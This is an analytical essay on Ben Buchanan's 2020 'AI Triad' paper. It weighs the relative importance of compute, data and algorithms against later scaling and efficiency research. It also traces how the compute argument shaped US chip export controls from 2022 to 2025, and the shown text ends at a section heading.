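# Ben Buchanan's "The AI Triad" (2020) and how its view of computing power has held up

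## What Buchanan claimed about data, algorithms and computing power in 2020

The AI triad is a name for the three inputs to modern artificial intelligence: data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity and AI, introduced the name in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, an August 2020 paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He wrote it for policymakers who have to make decisions about AI systems but do not build them. His 2020 views on computing power had practical consequences, because in 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where he advised on AI and helped to write the rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips.

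Those beliefs raise two separate questions. The first is which part of the triad contributes most to AI progress at a given time. The second is whether the leverage argument is right, meaning the claim that the United States and its allies can slow China's AI by restricting chips and the machines that make them. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because computing power could matter most and still cross borders despite the restrictions, or matter less than algorithms and still be the only input that customs officers can stop.

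Georgetown established CSET in January 2019, the year before the paper came out, to give the policy community nonpartisan analysis. CSET's focus for its first two years was AI and advanced computing, according to Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020). Buchanan had come to AI from the study of hacking, on which he had written two books. He began exploring AI around 2014 or 2015 because he "simply found it intriguing", he said in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

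### One sentence, three inputs

Buchanan opens the paper with a definition: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples. In expert systems, the older approach, programmers wrote down what human experts knew in a form that a computer could process. Buchanan concentrates on deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning. It relies on neural networks, which are large webs of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers little by little until the network does its task well.

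Data is the material the system learns from, such as labelled photographs or written text. The algorithm is the procedure for learning, though Buchanan uses the word loosely to include the network itself. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic. Researchers measure it by counting chips or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total used to build a model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance.

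Buchanan's running example is GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes. They built a network with about 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, then ran it on high-performance computers for days.

Each input has its own policy tools. For algorithms they are talent and visas, because people devise algorithms and can move. For data they are rules on collection and bias, and for compute they are chips and export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. A student on an AI safety course, who summarised the paper in 2026 as *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, describes what follows if each input is the decisive one. If algorithms are decisive, the scarce resource is the small number of researchers worldwide who can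 design new learning systems. If data is decisive, the state has a role that companies cannot fully take over, because it holds medical records, satellite imagery and intelligence archives. If compute is decisive, hardware becomes the chokepoint, and a government must also think about supplying compute to its own universities.

The same summary includes a useful objection to the slogan that data is the new oil. Data is not interchangeable the way barrels of oil are, so a billion consumer records will not train a military targeting system. Bias is a further problem, because a system that learns from prejudiced records reproduces the prejudice while appearing objective. The student quotes the paper's phrase for this effect, "money laundering for bias".

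AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) cites Buchanan for a triad of compute, data and skilled labour, with labour in place of algorithms. The substitution fits Buchanan's policy advice, since a government that wants better algorithms can do little except attract and train the people who write them.

### How far the paper ranks the inputs

Buchanan does not rank the three inputs in the paper. He calls it an enormous mistake to ignore compute and says it may be the most important part of the triad "if Sutton is right". He also says that priorities among the inputs shift over time, and he calls their ranking "an academic question rather than a policy one". A policymaker could accept all of these claims and still divide a budget evenly among the three inputs.

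The conditional refers to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial, error and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation win in the end "by a large margin". He describes a pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them, but later the program stops improving. A rival approach that relies on search or learning, and uses ever more computation, then overtakes it. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the methods that lost. The steadily falling cost of computation drives this pattern, because it makes far more computation available over a span slightly longer than a typical research project.

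Concluding from Sutton's essay that "compute is the most important input" takes an extra step. Sutton compares methods that make good use of more computation with methods that rely on human insight. Both are algorithms, so his essay is partly a claim about which algorithms to prefer. He hardly compares the importance of data with that of compute. He also assumes that cheaper computation eventually reaches every researcher, but a government that restricts a country's access to chips is trying to prevent that in that country.

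Buchanan and Sutton disagree about why IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Buchanan cites the victory as an example of encoded human knowledge, because grandmasters supplied much of the program's input. Sutton sees it as a triumph of massive search over human understanding of chess. Both descriptions are partly right, since the program used grandmasters' advice and special hardware. But if Sutton is right that search mattered more, compute was already decisive in a system that barely learned, and was therefore important before the deep learning that Buchanan was explaining.

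Computer scientists had long used this three-part division, as Buchanan acknowledges. OpenAI had named the same three factors in 2018, in the analysis from which he took his best-known number.

### The magazine article

That same summer, Buchanan made a stronger case to a wider public in a Foreign Affairs article, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". The full text, which Al Majalla republished under the same title, has the subtitle "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". The subtitle ranks computing power above data, but magazine editors often write subtitles, and the body of the article is more careful. There Buchanan calls compute "quietly essential", says that progress "grinds to a halt" without fast processors, and concludes that data and algorithms are critical but "mean little without the compute to back them up". He is claiming that compute is necessary, which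 doesn't imply that it matters more than the other two.

The article gives a reason the paper doesn't for singling out compute, even if all three inputs are necessary. Buchanan writes that China does well in data and algorithms, but that the United States and its allies have a structural advantage in compute, which policymakers had been treating as a boring commodity.

Buchanan supports the claim that compute had changed AI with two numbers. The first is a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 in the compute used to train top AI projects. He calculates that a phone battery that lasted one day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018 if it had improved as fast. The 300,000-fold figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which put the doubling time at 3.4 months. The rise over the same period would have been only sevenfold under Moore's law, the trend by which the computing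 power of leading chips doubles about every two years.

A longer version of the post, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, explains the method. The comparison runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network that took five to six days to train on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's researchers counted the operations directly when a published description gave enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually a third. The two methods gave similar results for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second, kept up for a day.) The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

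The trend was a less reliable guide to the future. The 2017 Go program used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, the model that Buchanan highlighted in 2020, used 3,640, only about twice as much, whereas a doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a rise of several hundredfold. The comparison is rough, since the two systems do different things and a larger run may have gone unpublished, but later data also suggests slower growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, which compounds to nearly 5,000-fold over six years, far less than 300,000-fold.

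Buchanan's second number is the one for GPT-3. He describes its compute as enough for 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second, every second, for a day. Despite the wording this is a total and not a speed, and it converts directly:

3,640 × 10^15 operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The result agrees with the 3.14 × 10^23 that Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

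GPT-3's training compute was roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. By OpenAI's way of counting, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every fragment of text. The backward pass, in which training corrects the parameters, raises the total to about three times that, or six FLOP per parameter per fragment. With 175 billion parameters, a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP implies that about 300 billion fragments went through the network. (Buchanan's "almost a trillion words" in the article is the size of the collection before the engineers filtered it.) A laboratory cannot use more compute to train a model of this kind without enlarging the network or feeding it more text, so the contribution of each input cannot be cleanly separated from the others. That may be the best defence of Buchanan's remark that the ranking is academic.

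AlphaGo Zero is a friendlier case for the subtitle. It produced its own training games, so compute in effect manufactured the data.

Buchanan names three causes of the growth in compute: better chips under Moore's law, the use of many chips in parallel, and chips designed for machine learning. OpenAI had attributed most of the growth to parallel use and to researchers' willingness to pay for it. Some of the parallel gains came from new training methods, so algorithms account for part of the growth.

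### The leverage argument

Buchanan did not set out his case for restricting chips as a formal argument. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The capability of AI systems follows the compute that goes into them.
2. Better algorithms or more data cannot readily replace missing compute.
3. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment, the machines that manufacture chips.
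4. Governments can write controls that cover the right goods, and can enforce them.
5. The damage to China's AI outweighs the spur that controls give to China's own chip industry.

Buchanan gives the most evidence for his claim that a few countries dominate the supply of chips. American firms led in chip-design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Firms from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 percent of its chips, and non-Chinese companies made half of those produced in the country. China had been trying to catch up for decades. In 1977 its planners expected to be internationally competitive within several years, and a state fund created in 2014 aimed to meet 80 percent of the country's demand by 2030. Rising costs protected the leaders, since a new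 factory cost upward of $20 billion and some machines cost more than $100 million each.

Buchanan supports the link between compute and capability with GPT-3 and the growth figures. These show that the two rose together, but not that more compute caused the gains in capability. Stronger evidence was just appearing in scaling laws, which are empirical patterns that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow.

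Buchanan says very little about substitution, and this is where his argument was most open to criticism. OpenAI had listed important results that needed only modest compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design GPT-3 uses. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one forty-thousandth of GPT-3's total. An idea that important can come from a small laboratory and spread to any country where people read the paper. But turning it into GPT-3 took about forty thousand times as much compute, so the example supports both Buchanan and his critics.

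Buchanan's only evidence that export controls can work is a 2018 case in which the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block the export of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China. One machine of that size, from one country, is about the easiest export to stop, whereas chips are small and numerous. "The AI Triad" doesn't discuss smuggling or the staff and money available to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

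Buchanan himself worried that export controls could spur Chinese industry. Controls on chips or on equipment, he wrote, "might well have diminishing marginal returns", because a market without Western competitors could help Chinese firms in the long run. He concluded that limiting equipment "may therefore be the most promising approach", since China was less likely to develop the machines by itself. This approach also fits his aim of keeping China reliant on existing producers. A country that can buy foreign chips but not the tools to make its own remains a customer, and it has less reason to build a whole industry than a country that can buy neither. He added that the window for action was probably closing, but did not say when.

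### What can be scored

Neither text gives probabilities or dates for particular AI capabilities, so Buchanan can't be scored as a forecaster. His statement that compute matters most "if Sutton is right" is conditional, so it can't be proved wrong on its own, and a ranking that he called academic is hardly a prediction. Several of his claims can still be tested by asking whether compute remained central to progress after 2020 or gave way to methods that needed less of it, whether the allied hold on chips and equipment lasted, and whether restrictions slowed China's AI. Events can also provide evidence about his view that equipment was the better target for restrictions.

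Buchanan later described his argument more firmly than he had written it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said the article had argued "that we should stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power". This is a fair paraphrase of the article's subtitle, but it omits his sentence calling data and algorithms critical, and it differs greatly from what the paper said. He also called computing power "the fulcrum" and dated this conviction to 2018–2020. He acknowledged that he had arrived at the White House with hypotheses he believed were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone", and he thought events had since borne them out. He disclosed that he does some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity firms.

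Buchanan's position shifted most clearly on export controls. In 2020, he warned of diminishing returns and prioritized controls on chipmaking equipment over controls on chips. He later said that his view in government "was always maximalist". The 2020 texts are a fairer test of his views because he wrote them before he had a policy to defend.

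## Has computing power mattered more than data and algorithms?

The leverage argument has two premises about AI itself: capability follows compute, and better algorithms or more data cannot readily replace compute. The evidence since 2020 broadly supports the first premise. It supports the second for developers that want to lead, but much less for those content to reach the same capability a year or two later.

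### What the scaling laws measured

The best evidence for the first premise was already public when Buchanan wrote. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and predicts. They recorded each model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. If a developer splits compute sensibly between a larger network and more text, they found, the loss follows a simple curve:

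L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant estimated from the experiments. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by roughly 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. The formula doesn't measure how much a lower loss improves code or reduces factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence about capability.

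The curve was useful because it was regular. It held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, so a company could estimate the result of a larger training run before paying for it. Details of design mattered surprisingly little. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss. That fits Sutton's view that scale matters more than ingenuity, at least among transformers. But the slope can differ between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

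Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to spend a budget, and it turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally. The trade-off follows from the same rule that gives GPT-3's compute:

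training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer can therefore cut the parameters to a quarter, quadruple the text and use the same amount of computing power for training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by comparing Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, with their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives roughly equal amounts of training computation, about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed much less computing power to run because it was a quarter of the size.

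The earlier error came partly from the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the steps taken in training shrink. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which distorted their estimates of what shorter runs could achieve. Most of their models were also very small. For two years, developers who followed their advice built models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

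Extra compute doesn't explain Chinchilla's lead. The credit could go to data, since Chinchilla read almost five times as much text, or to algorithms, since the discovery was a better rule for dividing a budget. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results shows why the question has no clean answer:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

No model's loss can fall below E. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. If a developer only enlarges the network, the third term stays the same and soon limits further improvement. Compute doesn't appear separately because N and D together determine how much of it training requires. A workable ranking therefore has to be based on a narrower question, such as which input grew most or which was hardest to replace.

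### Growth slowed but stayed fast

Compute has grown, but more slowly than the trend Buchanan cited. In *AI and Compute* (January 2022), Lohn and Musser of CSET, where Buchanan had worked until 2021, argued that a doubling every 3.4 months could not last. They calculated that a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would cost more than $450 million to train at Google's cloud prices. If the trend continued, training a single model would cost more than annual US GDP by mid-2026, and even rapidly falling chip prices would delay that by less than a year.

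The supply of chips set an earlier limit. By the end of 2025, a model on the trendline would need every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) in every data centre for three years. This estimate relied on rough guesses about how many chips existed, but the trendline rose so fast that having ten times as many chips would delay the limit by only a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. That is a doubling about every 5.2 months. Over six years the two rates lead to very different places:

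Old trend: 2^(72 / 3.4) ≈ 2.4 million-fold

Epoch AI's trend: 5^6 ≈ 16,000-fold

The old trend overshoots by a factor of about 150, so Lohn and Musser were right that it would break. They were also right that growth would slow but not stop. They expected future progress to depend more on algorithms than on scaling up compute, and urged governments to put talent ahead of outspending rivals on compute. That advice has held up less well, because developers found ways to spend far more on compute.

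Since 2020, compute has grown more because companies were willing to spend more than because its price fell, which was Sutton's explanation for its success. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly match the fivefold annual growth in compute, though they cover different periods.

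### The case for people and better methods

CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, run in June and July of that year, also asked AI researchers what held them back. CSET's report on the survey drew on more than 400 researchers in universities and companies. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they pursued. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, who analysed the same survey for a conference paper, counted more than 500 US participants and found little difference between academia and industry in this respect. CSET concluded that compute was not "an all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress.

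This is good evidence about AI research in general but weaker evidence about the models at the centre of the policy debate. Musser, the report's lead author, urged AI commentators to make policy proposals that suit the whole field, not just "a few important but anomalous language models". Those few models soon became governments' main concern. CSET had finished its survey months before ChatGPT was released. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough. Researchers tend to choose projects that fit the machines they have, so they may not notice a shortage of compute.

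Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are stronger evidence against Buchanan. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared 230 models and estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach the same performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Because the two effects multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, compute accounts for about three-fifths of the combined gain, which still leaves a large share for algorithms. Ho and colleagues also thought that compute had probably dominated recent progress.

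*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a more recent Epoch AI newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, compares GPT-3, the model Buchanan singled out, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, which implies that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of two to five each year. The author's best guess for all kinds of training is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent range from two to 50. What to measure is also contested. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, warns that some similar-looking estimates concern the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one.

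DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made these numbers a political issue when it seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, within months and with less training compute. If efficiency improves that quickly, a country with fewer chips can follow close behind. The usual reply is that the leader can apply the same efficiency gains to more chips. That would keep the leader ahead, but it wouldn't stop the follower from reaching a given level of capability.

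A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model in about 3.3 years if better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. The delay is 2.1 years if the compute needed falls to a third each year, and one year if it falls to a tenth. The leader will have advanced by then. A delay of this size may be decisive when the goal depends on staying ahead, such as winning customers, but it only postpones the day a rival gains some fixed and dangerous ability.

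### Why the savings may depend on scale

That calculation assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that it doesn't. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. In total, they could account for less than a hundredfold saving in small models, far short of 22,000.

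The explanation they offer is that the most important improvements pay off more at larger scale. They trained transformers alongside LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. At an easy target for the loss, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM. At a harder target it needed only a twenty-ninth. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023:

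352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule make up 88 percent of this saving. For a model trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be twentyfold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. A developer with few chips would then gain little from ideas that greatly help a rival with many. It would also struggle to find such ideas, since a method that works very well at large scale can give ordinary results in a small test. If this is right, restrictions on compute also slow algorithmic progress, and Buchanan's case is stronger than he made it.

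The evidence is only suggestive. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the result depends on extrapolating curves far beyond the data. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. Epoch AI's essayist takes the argument seriously but describes the method as "heroically extrapolating".

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data cut the compute needed for training 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han combined model designs from those years with public collections of text from the same period, trained each pairing on up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025,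 curators were drawing on scrapes of the whole internet and were training programs to pick out the most useful pages.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing work on model design, because much of it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training stable and spreading it over more chips. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Both studies were small, so neither settles what has driven progress at the frontier.

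### Compute that produces data

Buchanan described compute mainly as an input to training. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, more of the progress has come from compute used in other ways. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so its performance depends partly on inference compute. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though reasoning models cost far more to run.

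Developers teach this skill largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Every attempt uses inference compute, and the successful attempts act as training data, much as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself did. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a newsletter article from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from this later stage of training.

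The shift complicates the evidence for the first premise. An Epoch AI essayist notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which seems to contradict the link between the two. But companies publish too little about the later stages of training for outsiders to measure the trend, and the usual totals may leave out some of the compute used.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, makes the three inputs even harder to separate. So does a related technique called distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That 3 percent leaves out the compute already used to train the teacher, so it overstates how far a better method can replace hardware. This partly supports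 the second premise, because compute was still necessary, and partly weakens it, because the developer who benefits from the compute need not be the one who owned the chips.

These pressures have led developers to depart even from Chinchilla's rule, which minimises the computing power needed to train a model but ignores the computing power needed to run it. A company that expects to run a model constantly is better off training a smaller network on far more text than the rule advises, because each answer then takes less computing power. Patel and Han put this extra training at up to 100 times the Chinchilla level for frontier models.

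The three inputs are still a reasonable list of what a developer has to obtain. Developers still buy data from people, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to an Epoch AI essay. But the inputs are no longer separate quantities, because a laboratory can now use compute to produce data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the author doubts that a shortage of data could still stop AI progress from accelerating.

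AI may also come to do more of the work of developing algorithms. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from the use of AI. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. But a month later, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that the head of Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors.

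The two accounts are compatible if AI has taken over much of the work while the rest has become harder, but both come from a company with a product to promote. If the later account is right, a laboratory can use inference compute for some of the research that once required more scientists. Buchanan's policy for algorithms was to attract talented people, and computing power would then substitute for some of that talent.

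## How computing power became the basis of US policy

The Biden administration centered much of its AI policy on chips because customs officers can stop them, unlike ideas or text. Several of the officials who pushed for this approach had worked at CSET.

### From Georgetown to the White House

Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, according to *Ben Buchanan*, his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He was initially director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. He then became White House Special Advisor for AI and coordinated the administration's work on the subject. His host at a think-tank event in December 2024 listed the two roles in that order (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). A biography from the audiobook publisher Tantor, also titled *Ben Buchanan*, adds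 a post as assistant director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

In his interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan credits the chip controls to a small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that compute was important: Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Some of them had been discussing the subject for a while. Buchanan thanked Chhabra and Collins in the acknowledgements of his 2020 paper. Chhabra had been a senior fellow at CSET, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, also took a senior technology post in the White House.

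Buchanan says that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave the group "a lot of rope" while most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. In September 2022 Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and the first chip rule followed in October. Buchanan remembers a colleague telling him that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but that government was practice. He doesn't resent the slow process, since the decision would cut a vast country off from an important technology and hurt Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. He says nobody raised with him what he considers the best counterargument, that the government couldn't enforce such rules. Chinese firms could use subsidiaries to get round them, and BIS was chronically short of money.

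This history is good evidence that the 2020 argument had influence, but it doesn't independently confirm that the argument was right, because the officials who got it adopted already believed it when they took office. Buchanan's part is also hard to separate from that of his colleagues. He claims no credit for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and praises Chhabra and Khan for their work on it.

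The controls rested on more than a theory of AI. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He and his colleagues had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. The text of the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), largely supports him. BIS's reasons included the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, signals intelligence and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and said it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for purposes contrary to US interests. But an official who thought data mattered more than compute in AI could still have supported the rule, to keep China from using the chips to simulate nuclear explosions.

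### How chip performance became a legal test

To restrict "advanced" chips, BIS needed a definition that an exporter could apply to a product's specifications. Under the 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

1. It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
2. It scored at least 4,800 when its speed, in trillions of operations per second, was multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

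The multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale. A chip can do more operations per second if it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Under the formula, 600 trillion operations on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer advertised. It included the first condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections between the chips leave them idle while they wait for data.

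BIS would normally refuse the licence. It also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Without it, the controls would have missed most of Nvidia's best chips, which are made in Taiwan. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China.

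The government was less strict about chipmaking equipment than about chips, which reversed Buchanan's 2020 priorities. The administration negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments rather than using the foreign direct product rule to ban foreign equipment outright. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan calls a blanket ban the more aggressive option and lists equipment among the areas where he would have liked to do more, and sooner.

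Nvidia's A800 shows how much depended on the two conditions. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market by modifying the A100, its leading chip of 2020. The A800 kept the A100's speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Nvidia cut the speed of its connection to other chips from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. The calculation under the 2022 rule is short:

Score: 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800

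Connection: 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600

The restriction applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 in China without reducing its arithmetic speed.

BIS revised the test in October 2023. It dropped the speed of the connection and added a measure called performance density, changes that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as a response to workarounds. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either of two limits, as National Law Review (2023) explains. One was the old score of 4,800. The other applied to chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800 measures about 826 square millimetres:

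4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

The A800 therefore exceeded both limits, and either would have been enough.

The density limit makes it harder to avoid the rule by dividing a fast chip into several slower ones. If Nvidia had cut the A800 into three equal parts, each would have scored 1,664 with a density of 6.04 and still needed a licence. Four parts would have scored 1,248 each and fallen outside the rule, but the customer would have had to connect four times as many chips. BIS also created a second category for weaker chips, covering those with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS's reason, which was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

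Buchanan says that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure in 2022, which would have kept the A800 out of China from the start. He would also have sooner restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The administration did not restrict it until a couple of years after the first chip rule. The 2022 test explicitly left out the connection between a chip and its memory. That connection often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters while it generates an answer. The omission mattered more after 2024, as developers got more of their progress from inference compute.

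### Counting operations and capping countries

President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, set its threshold by total compute rather than speed. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the work to the government and share its safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

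GPT-3 was trained with about 1/320 of the compute needed to reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3's level, as Epoch AI's trend implies, it would have reached the threshold in about 3.6 years, so the order was aimed at models that companies would train from about the beginning of 2024. A developer with 30,000 A800s running at a third of their rated speed would need roughly a year to reach the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, so the kind of data still affected how much compute a developer could use before it had to report.

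A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is easy to check but goes out of date. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, then two years later a developer can match a model at the threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, without having to report it. A threshold for training compute also misses gains from letting a finished model work longer on each answer. Buchanan still defends the requirement as a light burden. He told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had estimated that complying takes about one employee's working day a year.

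In January 2025, in the administration's last days, BIS issued its most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, with the stated purpose of regulating the global spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement, with exceptions, that took general effect on May 15, 2025. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes were still refused almost automatically. Most other countries each had a limit of 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, on the same scale that gives the A800 a score of 4,992. That was enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a later chip that scores roughly 15,800. Companies could obtain more by meeting security conditions.

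The framework went well beyond the 2020 argument. Buchanan had written about denying compute to China, and the 2022 and 2023 rules did so by limiting the performance of each chip. The framework also limited how much compute a friendly country could accumulate, and it required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

### Compute for universities

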